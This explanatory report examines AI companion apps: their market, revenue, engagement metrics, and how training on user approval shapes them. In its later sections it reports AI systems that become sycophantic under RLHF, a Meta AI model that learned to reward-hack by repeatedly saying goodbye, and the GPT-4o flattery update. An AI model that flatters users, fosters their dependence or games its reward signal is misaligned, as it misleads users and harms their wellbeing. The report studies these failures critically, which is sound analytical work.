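# Commercial engagement and user wellbeing in AI companionship products

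## What AI companions are and how they earn money

An AI companion is a conversational AI product that people use for an ongoing personal relationship rather than for a task. They may treat it as a friend, partner, mentor or character in a continuing story. A large language model, the kind of system that also runs ChatGPT, generates the text. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes three layers that a dedicated product adds to the model: a written persona, a memory of what the user has said, and humanlike cues such as typing indicators, pauses and the occasional "um".

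The appeal of AI companions long predates the current technology. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, and people confided in it even though its best-known script only turned their sentences back into questions. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as an empathetic chatbot rather than an assistant. Its current operator claims about 660 million users, but that figure is unaudited.

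Much of the dispute about AI companions concerns how companies earn money from them. A company does well when people use its product often and like each reply, but the reply a lonely person most wants may do them no good over a year. This raises the question of whether a company can withhold such replies and stay in business.

### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Some companies sell mainly companionship. Luka released Replika in 2017. Its founder had earlier used a dead friend's messages to train a chatbot. Character.AI, which two former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. It had more than 20 million monthly users and 18 million characters by May 2026, but filed for bankruptcy that October. Chai also offers user-made characters, which users swipe through in a feed. Tolan gives each user an animated alien to talk to.

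ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are general assistants offered for questions, writing, code and errands, but some people also use them for company. Whether that makes them companions depends on the definition, and two US states have written definitions into law. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion by its design, as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, often with a good deal of personalisation. The definition adopted at the start of this section is based on use, so it also covers ChatGPT when someone tells it about their day every night.

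Including general-purpose chatbots changes the scale of the subject. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that estimates app use and spending. If, purely for illustration, one in a hundred of those users used it for company, that would be ten million people, about half of Character.AI's monthly audience. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* acknowledges that a more accurate estimate would need data from more of the general-purpose platforms.

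General assistants and Replika also differ commercially. In *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, Moore (2026) found that the heaviest-spending tenth of US consumers who pay for AI account for roughly half of the spending observed, and that they disproportionately buy tools for coding, productivity and creative work. A general assistant could probably lose some late-night conversation without much damage to its income, but Replika has no comparable income from other uses to offset such a loss.

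### The size of the market

The most reliable figures are analytics firms' estimates of what each app earns through the Apple and Google app stores. Rijo reports that one such firm, Appfigures, counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them new that year. By July 2025, users had downloaded companion apps about 220 million times and spent $221 million on them. They spent $82 million of that in the first half of 2025, 64 percent more than a year earlier, and revenue per download had risen from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18.

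The top tenth of the apps earn 89 percent of the revenue. Based on the half-year figure, that would leave about $9 million for the other 300 or so, or around $30,000 each on average.

Newer figures suggest growth, though they aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Rijo puts revenue for the romantic and adult segment alone at $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, across 214 apps. According to a method note in Appfigures' *AI Apps Break Revenue Records (And It's Not Just ChatGPT)*, the firm normally reports what developers keep after app store fees, so part of the apparent growth may come from comparing older figures after fees with newer ones before fees. Even with 30 percent deducted for fees, the 2026 figure would be about $114 million, well above the 2025 total for the whole category. DigitalToday (2026) reports a Sensor Tower estimate that purchases in companion apps rose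 about 30 percent from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, faster than in any other kind of generative AI app. PolyBuzz and Chai earned the most, followed by the Korean app Zeta.

Time spent in companion apps has grown more slowly than their revenue. Americans spent about 705 million hours in these apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 580 million a year earlier, according to Sensor Tower data reported by DatingNews. Their time on dating and social discovery apps fell from 330 million hours to 280 million over the same period.

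Companion apps are still a small part of consumer AI. *Global app spending overtakes mobile games for the first time* (Thubron, 2026) reports that AI apps of all kinds took more than $5 billion through the app stores in 2025, including $3.4 billion for ChatGPT alone. Doubling the $82 million gives companion apps roughly 3 percent of that total. The true share could be higher or lower, because store data leave out advertising and payments on companies' own websites, for both companion apps and general assistants.

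Grand View Research's *AI Companion Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* (2026) values the market at $36.79 billion in 2025 and expects it to reach $317.96 billion by 2033. The 2025 figure is about seven times what consumers spent in app stores on AI apps of every kind, so it must cover more than Replika and its rivals. Grand View Research uses "AI companion" to mean almost any helpful software. The report divides the market into consumers, businesses, healthcare and education, and it profiles Amazon, IBM and Zoom alongside Character.AI and Luka. An earlier edition, which valued the market at $28.19 billion in 2024, gives as examples a Zoom feature called AI Companion that summarises workplace conversations, an IBM customer service assistant, and software that controls smart homes.

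GII Research's *AI Companion Platform Market* estimates the market it covers at $598 million in 2025, about a sixtieth of Grand View's figure. Even this smaller figure includes systems for businesses. The store data, though incomplete, are a better guide to what companies earn from people who want companionship.

### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the main source of income for AI companion products. Character.AI's basic service is free, and its paid tier costs $9.99 a month. Replika advertises "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection" in its top tier, according to company documentation quoted in *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* (Ruchica S, 2026). Replika's other paid features include voice messages and a relationship status. The advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, cited by Rijo, estimates that fewer than 5 percent of companion-app users subscribe.

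In-app purchases are payments made through the Apple or Google store, for subscriptions as well as one-off items such as message credits or virtual gifts. Linky AI, which has more than 10 million downloads on Google's store, took in about $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, according to Sensor Tower data in Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

Companies also earn some money from the other 95 percent by showing them advertisements. Chai does this for free users in some countries, and Character.AI has tested advertisements in its social feed, according to the private research firm Sacra. The company Kontext raised $10 million in 2025 to place advertisements inside AI conversations. Advertising revenue is still modest by industry standards. Moore finds that essentially all AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions or usage charges, though Sacra puts OpenAI's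 advertising revenue at $1 billion a year as of August 2026. Advertising also ties income to use more directly than a flat subscription does, because companies can show more advertisements the longer people use the product.

Chat data bring in little money directly, but they are valuable for training models. Companies can infer some of what users like from ratings, requests for a different reply and abandoned conversations. Otherwise, they would have to pay people to judge replies. Chai Research, which makes Chai, trained one of its models on 100 million such signals.

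Investors give a company money now for profits it may make later, and they commonly judge its prospects by growth in users and revenue. The same company, under the name CHAI AI (2026), claimed in a press release that it had annual revenue of over $80 million and an estimated valuation of $2.4 billion, about thirty times that revenue. Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders.

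### What a product team watches

Companies track the use of their products with a few measures, including monthly and daily active users. Monthly active users are the people who open an app at least once in a month, and daily active users are those who open it on a given day. If an app has a million monthly active users and an average of 200,000 daily active users, the average monthly user opens it on six days out of thirty. Chai had more than 1.4 million daily active users by January 2025, according to Latent Space's podcast interview with its founder, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*.

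Session length is the duration of one visit, in minutes or messages. Many teams also add up each user's visits to get time per day. For general assistants, Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports, based on a consumer panel, that Americans who use Meta AI spend about 9.5 minutes a day in it, and those who use ChatGPT spend about 22.

Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period, often one day, one week or thirty days after they joined. Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a set period. Small changes in churn matter a great deal to a subscription business. If a constant 10 percent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months and, at $9.99 a month, pays about $100. If churn is 8 percent instead, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and pays about $125, which is 25 percent more.

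Revenue per user is income divided by the number of users, including those who pay nothing. If 5 percent of the hypothetical app's million users subscribe at $9.99 a month, it takes in $499,500 a month, or about 50 cents per user, before app store fees. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's app made less than 50 cents per US user in September 2025 and $2.76 by May 2026.

To find out which changes move these numbers, a team runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions of the product and comparing their behaviour. The invented app might give 50,000 new users its current model and another 50,000 a chattier one. If 20 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second are still active after thirty days, the chattier model very likely caused the difference, because random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide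 in groups that large. The company then gives everyone the chattier model. The result is good evidence only about what the team measured while the test ran. At the time of the podcast, Chai was sending out more than 100 models a week to users for such tests.

While A/B tests compare whole versions of a product, a reward model scores single replies. Engineers train this second model to predict how well a reply will do on a chosen signal, such as a high rating or a longer conversation. They can then have the main model write several candidate replies and send the one with the highest predicted score, or train the main model to be more likely to write high-scoring replies. According to a timeline published by Chai Research, the company tuned its main model in May 2023 to make chat sessions less likely to end. A month later, it introduced the reward model with the 100 million signals to lengthen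 sessions and reduce how often users asked for a different reply.

Inference cost, the computing cost of generating replies, grows with every message, unlike most costs of running an app. Chai Research reserved another 1,000 specialised processors in November 2023 because demand had outgrown its capacity. OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025, according to Sacra. A subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same $9.99 as one who chats for ten minutes but costs the company many times more to serve, so the heaviest users are not automatically the most profitable.

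### Two replies to one message

Suppose a user who lives alone tells an AI companion that it is the only one who understands them. The company's model produces two possible replies. One reads: "I do understand you, and I love that you can tell me anything. I'm always here." The other reads: "I'm really glad you told me, and it sounds like a lonely week. Is there anyone you trust, even a little, who you could talk to about this as well?"

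Both replies are warm. The user may well rate the first more highly and keep chatting for an hour, although the second could also start a long conversation, perhaps about a sister the user has not called since spring. By morning the company will know the rating, how many minutes the user chatted and whether they came back, but it will learn whether anyone called the sister, and whether it helped, only if the user mentions it.

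## Engagement, approval and wellbeing: three things that can come apart

Engagement is how much someone uses a product, measured in messages, minutes, sessions or days active. Approval is how much the user likes a reply at the time. Companies infer it from ratings, from choices between replies and from whether the user keeps chatting. Wellbeing is how the user's life goes over time, including loneliness, mental health, human relationships and what the user endorses on reflection. Engagement and approval are easy to confuse because another message adds to engagement and can also be taken as a sign of approval.

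Engagement can rise while approval falls. Suppose a user wants help wording an apology to her brother. A good companion gets it right in four messages, and she rates it highly and leaves. A clumsier one takes twenty messages and irritates her, but its engagement, measured in messages, is five times as high.

A change that raises approval can also lower wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to discuss politics. The emotional-topics group liked the chatbot about 2 points more on a 100-point scale, but finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than the politics group. This small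 difference may have arisen because discussing politics helped people rather than because emotional conversations harmed them.

Engagement can fall while wellbeing rises. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman had turned to a Character.AI character after a breakup. About two months later she was seeing more of her friends and thinking less about her former partner, so she deleted the app, which the company counts as churn.

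### Three meanings of wellbeing

Wellbeing can mean a person's current mood, how their life turns out over months, or what they endorse on reflection. Kirk and colleagues measured the first two in the same people. They adjusted a chatbot's internal activity so that some versions were warmer and did more to build a relationship with the user, while others were colder. The warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, though the effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, the researchers found no discernible difference between the groups on standard questionnaires about loneliness, social contact, depression and anxiety.

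What people endorse can differ from both their engagement and their wellbeing. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that her companion's constant compliments made her more confident, yet she felt guilty about the bond and was trying to break away. Another, aged 18, had used an AI girlfriend to get through his exams and stopped needing her once they were over. Part of him wished it had never happened, even though the outcome seems good.

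Regret can also be misleading. A third interviewee hid his companion from friends who strongly opposed AI, and he hated lying to them. He might feel less ashamed if his friends were more tolerant, even if he used the app just as much. Endorsement is better evidence when the person is calm, knows how much they use the product and isn't mainly worried about what others will think.

### Kleinberg's two selves

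Companies usually have plenty of data on engagement and very little on wellbeing. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a company tries to infer wellbeing from engagement. They assume the company wants only to make its users happy, so any failure in their model comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

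Their analogy is a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self looks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as what the user really wants. They had posts and videos in mind, but an item can also be one reply from a companion. Four quantities then describe a session:

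- *v̄* is the average value of a reply to the reflective self, for as long as that self still wants to chat.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each reply that the reflective self wants to go on.
- *p*, which the authors call moreishness, is the probability that a reply hooks the impulsive self, so that the user continues without considering whether to stop.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one reply takes.

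A session has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) replies on average, and each reply brings a net gain of *v̄* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when a reply fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) replies on average, which bring no value and cost *W* each. Adding the phases together gives:

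Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net value = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if the expected net value is positive.

A higher span and higher moreishness both lengthen the session, but they push its net value in opposite directions. The value of a reply, *v̄*, isn't in the formula for session length and affects engagement only by helping to determine whether the user starts a session. A company therefore can't tell from longer sessions whether people are getting more out of the product or finding it harder to stop.

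Engagement can be a misleading measure of wellbeing even when users have no trouble stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The clumsy companion that needs twenty messages for an apology fits the second case. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

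### Two companies with the same session length

Suppose two companies' replies are equally valuable, with *v̄* = 3 and *W* = 1. Company A's users have a lot they want to talk about. Company B's users want a shorter chat but find it harder to stop after each reply.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Span, *q* | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, *p* | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Replies the user wants | 10 | 5 |
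| Replies after the user has had enough | 4 | 9 |
| Session length | 14 | 14 |
| Net value | (2 × 10) − 4 = 16 | (2 × 5) − 9 = 1 |

Both companies report sessions of 14 replies. Company A's users get 16 units of value from a session, while Company B's get 1, barely enough to make the visit worthwhile.

Suppose Company A runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version lengthens sessions. If the tests happen to select for moreishness, *p* can climb from 0.8 to just over 0.95. At that level, sessions have more than doubled, to almost 30 replies, while the value to users has fallen from 16 to almost nothing. If *p* rises slightly further, the reflective self stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users abruptly delete their accounts.

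A company could find out which kind of product it has by asking users after each session whether the time was well spent. In the model, Company A's users would report more value the longer the session, while Company B's would report less once sessions passed a certain length. A company could also ask users how long they had meant to stay, or suggest a break and count how many leave at once. Many more of Company B's users would leave at the break, because most of its replies go to users who have already had enough.

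The model simplifies people in ways that matter for companion products. Its users don't change from one session to the next, so they can't form a habit or grow attached. The alternative, *W*, is also fixed, although a person who chats every night may gradually have fewer friends to see instead.

### How much use people would rather do without

Economists have tried to measure the gap between how much people use social media and how much they want to use it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as the combination of habit formation, where use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen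 in advance.

In a test for habit formation, a random group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To detect self-control problems, the researchers let another random group set daily limits for each app, since people without such problems have little reason to want limits. Most of these limits couldn't be overridden immediately. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78 percent set ones that constrained their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, and on average participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

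The 22 minutes is a conservative estimate of the direct effect of self-control problems. Habit formation adds to that effect, because each day's excess use increases the next day's demand. An economic model fitted to these results combines the two and implies that people would use the six apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent less, if they had no self-control problems. The 31 percent is less certain than the 22 minutes because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants also weren't representative of Americans, though reweighting them to match the population increased the estimate.

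The average conceals large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. People can also overuse something by their own standards and still be better off for having it. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while single platforms give those users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in value.

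Using less also didn't make people much happier. The group paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an overall index of wellbeing, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. So the clearest evidence of harm here is that people didn't endorse their own use.

Some companion users describe the same pattern. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) includes accounts from teenagers who repeatedly deleted Character.AI and reinstalled it when they felt low. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees couldn't stay away from her companion for more than a few days and compared it to taking drugs. But these accounts come from people who asked for help on Reddit or volunteered for an interview, so we can't use them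 to estimate what share of all companion use is unwanted.

The exact figure of 31 percent shouldn't be applied to companions. A lower figure is plausible because a companion user has to write something to keep the conversation going, whereas a video feed can play by itself. Also, nobody stays with a private companion because all their friends are there. But companion users may be younger than the experiment's participants, whose average age was 34, and they may become attached to a character in a way that few people become attached to a feed.

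Limits would also mean something different for companions, because a lonely person who blocks one may lose the only conversation of the evening, not just some videos as on Instagram. That person might refuse a limit for this reason rather than from weak self-control. The experimental method applies to companions better than the estimate does. A companion company could offer limits to a random group of users and see who accepts them, who keeps them and how the users feel a few months later.

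### The case for trusting users' choices

When economists infer what people want from what they choose, they call it revealed preference. A serious argument for doing this with AI companions is that outsiders are bad at judging what is good for other people. One man told Chen and Hiniker that his mother was emotionally abusive, his stepfather was reserved, and he couldn't discuss some family matters with his friends. An outsider who knew only how many hours he spent with his companion might advise him to talk to his family. Outsiders may also be prejudiced. Several interviewees had hidden their companions because they expected to be thought pathetic or mad.

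Kleinberg's model gives this argument some support. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a person who keeps coming back expects to gain from it overall, even with Company B. Paying for another month is, if anything, a more deliberate choice than sending another message. If 31 percent of social media use comes from self-control problems, the other 69 percent has other causes. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, about 42 percent of people had no wish to change how much they used their phones. Reducing use indiscriminately would therefore take away a lot that people value.

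The best reply is that people's own choices conflict, and it doesn't assume that outsiders know better. Someone who sets a limit on Sunday and regrets hitting it on Tuesday has revealed two preferences, and counting only Tuesday's favours one over the other. When offered an easy way to set limits, most of Allcott and colleagues' participants did, so the objection to their behaviour came from the participants themselves.

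Preferences can also change with use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm chatbot for a month were keener to seek AI companionship in future than those who used a cold one, by about 6 points out of 100, but their psychological health was no better. When such a person later says they want a companion, the product has helped create the preference that would justify it. Human friendships also shape what people want, so the preference still counts for something, but it is weaker evidence that the product is good for them.

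The reasonable position is to give most weight to what users choose in advance and endorse later, and to check those judgments against how their lives are going. This doesn't mean a companion should overrule a user in conversation, which would raise further questions about paternalism.

### Is there an engagement–wellbeing paradox?

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companion apps have a more basic problem than misread data. In what it calls the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to solve. Users want relief and independence, but competition pushes developers to increase use and dependence.

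They describe three mechanisms. Constant affirmation makes users more and more invested in the app, until it becomes hard to leave. The relationship is also one-sided, because only the user can get hurt, and the developer can change the companion's personality or introduce new charges without asking. Finally, easy conversation with an AI may replace human relationships, so users stop practising the skills those relationships require.

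This is a conflict of interest, not strictly a paradox, because a business can profit from a problem it offers to relieve without any contradiction. A slimming club can make money from members who never lose weight, but also from members who do and who tell their friends. The conflict arises with a companion only if more use is bad for the user, the company gains from it, and the company can increase it without improving the product to the same degree. Any of these conditions can fail to hold. Most of the time Company A's users spend is time they want to spend, and a subscriber who chats for hours may cost more to serve than they pay.

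Muldoon and Parke concede that a service people value can partly align the interests of companies and users, and that the dynamics they describe don't affect every user. They also leave out general assistants such as ChatGPT because they consider the financial incentives behind them markedly different. But they insist that they are describing a structural feature of companion apps, not individual users' stories. That is fair as a claim about incentives, since a company can have a reason to deepen dependence even if most of its users never become dependent. It doesn't establish how often companies act on that incentive or how much harm follows.

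Kirk and colleagues compared changes in how much each person in their trial liked the chatbot over the month with changes in how sad they felt when conversations ended. Both increased for 45 percent of people. Another 23 percent felt sadder at parting while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency forming. Warm chatbots made this pattern more common, with about one extra case for every 23 people. The classification is rough and based on four weeks of self-reports, and nobody in the trial could choose to chat for longer. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment and the warmest put some people off, so a company can't assume that making a chatbot more affectionate will increase both attachment and liking.

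Such data wouldn't refute one part of Muldoon and Parke's argument. They hold that software can't understand or need anyone, and so can't meet a person's genuine emotional needs, however the person feels. If that is right, even a contented user is missing something. But the objection would also apply to an AI companion that a charity gave away and nobody overused, so it has little to do with engagement.

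### Three hard cases

A writer might role-play with an AI companion for three hours a day and be glad of it. Her engagement is very high, and *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) lists escapist role-play as one form of chatbot addiction. The paper also acknowledges that some critics doubt such addiction exists, because they see too little evidence that people suffer consequences or struggle to function. Spending three hours this way is not in itself a symptom, just as three hours of reading would not be. If she would plan the same three hours in advance, and she sleeps, meets her deadlines and sees the people she cares about, then engagement, approval and wellbeing are all high. If she were falling behind on her deadlines, her gladness would be weaker evidence that the role-play is good for her. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees enjoyed feeling loved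 unconditionally, but decided that the relationship was unhealthy because it kept him from his schoolwork.

A housebound user with no one else to talk to may depend on a companion completely. But emotional reliance means dependence that harms other relationships or daily life, and he may have no other relationships to harm. In the model, his alternative is worth less. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.5, the net value of Company B's app to him rises from 1 to 8, although the replies are exactly the same. His evenings with the companion should be judged against the alternatives he has now, but these shouldn't be treated as permanent, since a visitor or an online group might improve them. He is also vulnerable to changes in the product. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees lost access to her chat window after an update and learned that she might never get the conversation back.

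The bereaved user's case is harder to judge. She talks to a companion every night, feels better after each chat and rates it highly. She may sincerely say that she couldn't manage without it. But over some months she stops seeing her friends, so in that respect her wellbeing is falling. It isn't clear that the companion caused this, because grief can make people both withdraw and want comfort late at night. Seeing how her friendships change over time would help to separate the two explanations. The woman who deleted Character.AI after her breakup had also relied on it for a while, but her friends came back into her life as she used it less.

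If the bereaved user's friends stop calling, the value of her alternative also falls from 1 to 0.5, and the formula gives the same increase in net value as for the housebound man, from 1 to 8. But she has lost her friends' calls, possibly because of the app, whereas he had little else to begin with. In a survey, both could truthfully say they are better off with the companion tonight. Someone would have to know what her evenings were like before to tell the two cases apart.

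## How training on user approval shapes a companion

Companies train companions on user approval in four steps. They record how users react, train a reward model to predict those reactions, use the reward model to choose or reinforce replies, and run an A/B test to decide which version to release. Information about wellbeing can be lost at every step, even if everyone at the company wants users to be better off.

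### From a reaction to a release

Logs of users' reactions seldom show what happened to those users afterwards, such as whether someone who felt understood only by the companion ever rang their sister. They also overrepresent users who tend to react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that Meta AI users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand.

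Engineers then turn the log into training examples for the reward model. Each example contains a stretch of conversation, a reply, and a label of 1 if the user gave the reply a heart or 0 if not. The label is 1 whether the reply got its heart by helping the user or by flattering them. If the conversation contains signs that the user is getting lonelier, the reward model learns to use them only to predict hearts.

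Most developers combine the reward model's scores with other signals, such as measures of accuracy or safety, before using them to select replies or train the main model. User wellbeing affects the result only to the extent that one of those signals happens to reflect it.

A/B tests are a weak check because they usually measure reactions, session length or retention, which are close to the signals used in training. If a model has become better at collecting hearts by flattering people, a test that counts hearts will favour it. Conversations with the winning version then become the next batch of training data. The advocacy group Center for Humane Technology describes this loop in *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, where a more engaging companion brings in more chat, which the company can use to make it more engaging still.

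### How a mild preference becomes a habit

A company can change a companion a great deal by choosing among its model's replies, without changing the model itself. Suppose one in five of the model's replies is flattering, and the reward model always scores flattering replies above plain ones. If the company sends the highest-scoring of four candidates, the user gets a plain reply only when all four are plain. The probability of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the share of flattering replies rises from 20 percent to about 59 percent.

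Training can have a similar effect even when people prefer flattery only slightly. Engineers often assume that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the two replies' scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people choose the flattering reply over the plain one 60 percent of the time, the flattering reply's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

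In a standard form of training, a penalty keeps the model from straying too far from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between this penalty and the score multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. A weaker penalty means a larger *β*, so *β* measures how hard the company is optimising. If only flattery affects the score, each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 1.5, starting from one to four, or 20 percent. The share of flattering replies is 27 percent at *β* = 1, 66 percent at *β* = 5 and 94 percent at *β* = 10. At *β* = 10, people get a plain reply only 6 percent of the time, although they would have preferred one 40 percent of the time.

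*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general condition for when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that train a model on people's judgments of its replies, increases sycophancy. Roughly, it does so if, among the replies the model would originally have given, the ones that agree with the user score higher on average than the rest. The paper also proposes a correction, which finds the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, but without any increase in agreement. That would require a way to measure agreement, and a company also worried about dependence would have to measure dependence separately.

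The rater's mood may matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats the rater's state as a source of bias distinct from sycophancy, which concerns whether a reply agrees with the user's beliefs. This seems especially relevant to companions, because many people turn to them when tired, lonely or upset.

### Chai's experiment

Chai Research gave an early and unusually frank account of this kind of training in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers argued that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. They took their training labels from users' behaviour instead of paying people to rank replies.

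The researchers tried three kinds of label. The first counted a reply as good if the user kept writing afterwards, and the second if the user didn't ask for a different reply. The third used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies. About 84 percent of these ratings were four stars, so they did little to separate good replies from excellent ones.

The chatbot was GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, which the company had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. A much smaller reward model scored four candidates for each reply, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Choosing from sixteen candidates lengthened conversations by about another 14 percent, but generating them cost four times as much. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

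Most of the A/B tests lasted about twelve hours and compared the average number of messages users sent in a conversation. If a reward model beat the previous best, the researchers ran a longer test with at least 10,000 new users in each group and followed them for thirty days. One such test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
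|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 percent of users would otherwise have stayed for a month, a 30.3 percent increase would bring that to about 13 percent. Irvine and colleagues don't report the underlying rate.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. A reward model that predicted whether users would ask for another reply raised retention twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. The margins of error, about 4.5 points on each retention figure, don't easily explain the gap. Perhaps bad replies drive people away, while some replies that prolong a chat are only moreish in Kleinberg's sense. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody asked users whether they had wanted to keep chatting.

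The paper's summary says that conversations became up to 70 percent longer and that this "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30 percent. But the group with 30 percent better retention had conversations only 17 percent longer, so the two figures don't describe the same group. The paper also seems unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results. Its main finding is that a small reward model trained on free behavioural data made noticeably more people stay for a month. This finding is still credible because the company assigned users to groups at random. The experiment didn't measure whether those people were better off for staying.

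### Hearts and goodbyes on Meta AI

While Chai trained mostly for engagement, Han and colleagues at Meta trained for approval, which they measured by the heart reactions users gave. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They built a reward model from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

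The team compared three versions of Meta AI that gave hearts a weight of zero, 0.1 or 0.3 in training. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users. The 0.1 weight increased hearts by about 10 percent, and the 0.3 weight increased them by 28 percent, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The helpfulness reward model separately scored these two versions 4 and 16 percent lower, respectively, than the version with no weight on hearts.

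In manual checks, the replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The biggest increases in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The same training might therefore change a companion app more than it changes a general assistant.

The training also had an unwanted side effect. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models learned this pattern, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a model scores well without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

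In this case, training for approval probably worked against engagement. A companion trained on continued conversation would be more likely to ask extra questions than to say goodbye more often. The choice of training signal can therefore push a companion toward or away from engagement, regardless of what is good for the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind was the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a general assistant and then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The company explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the events in a *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*,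 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how current its information was. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

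Training changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a plain one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 points above. Adding either one to the main signal still leaves the flattering reply 0.4 points behind, but adding both puts it 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery.

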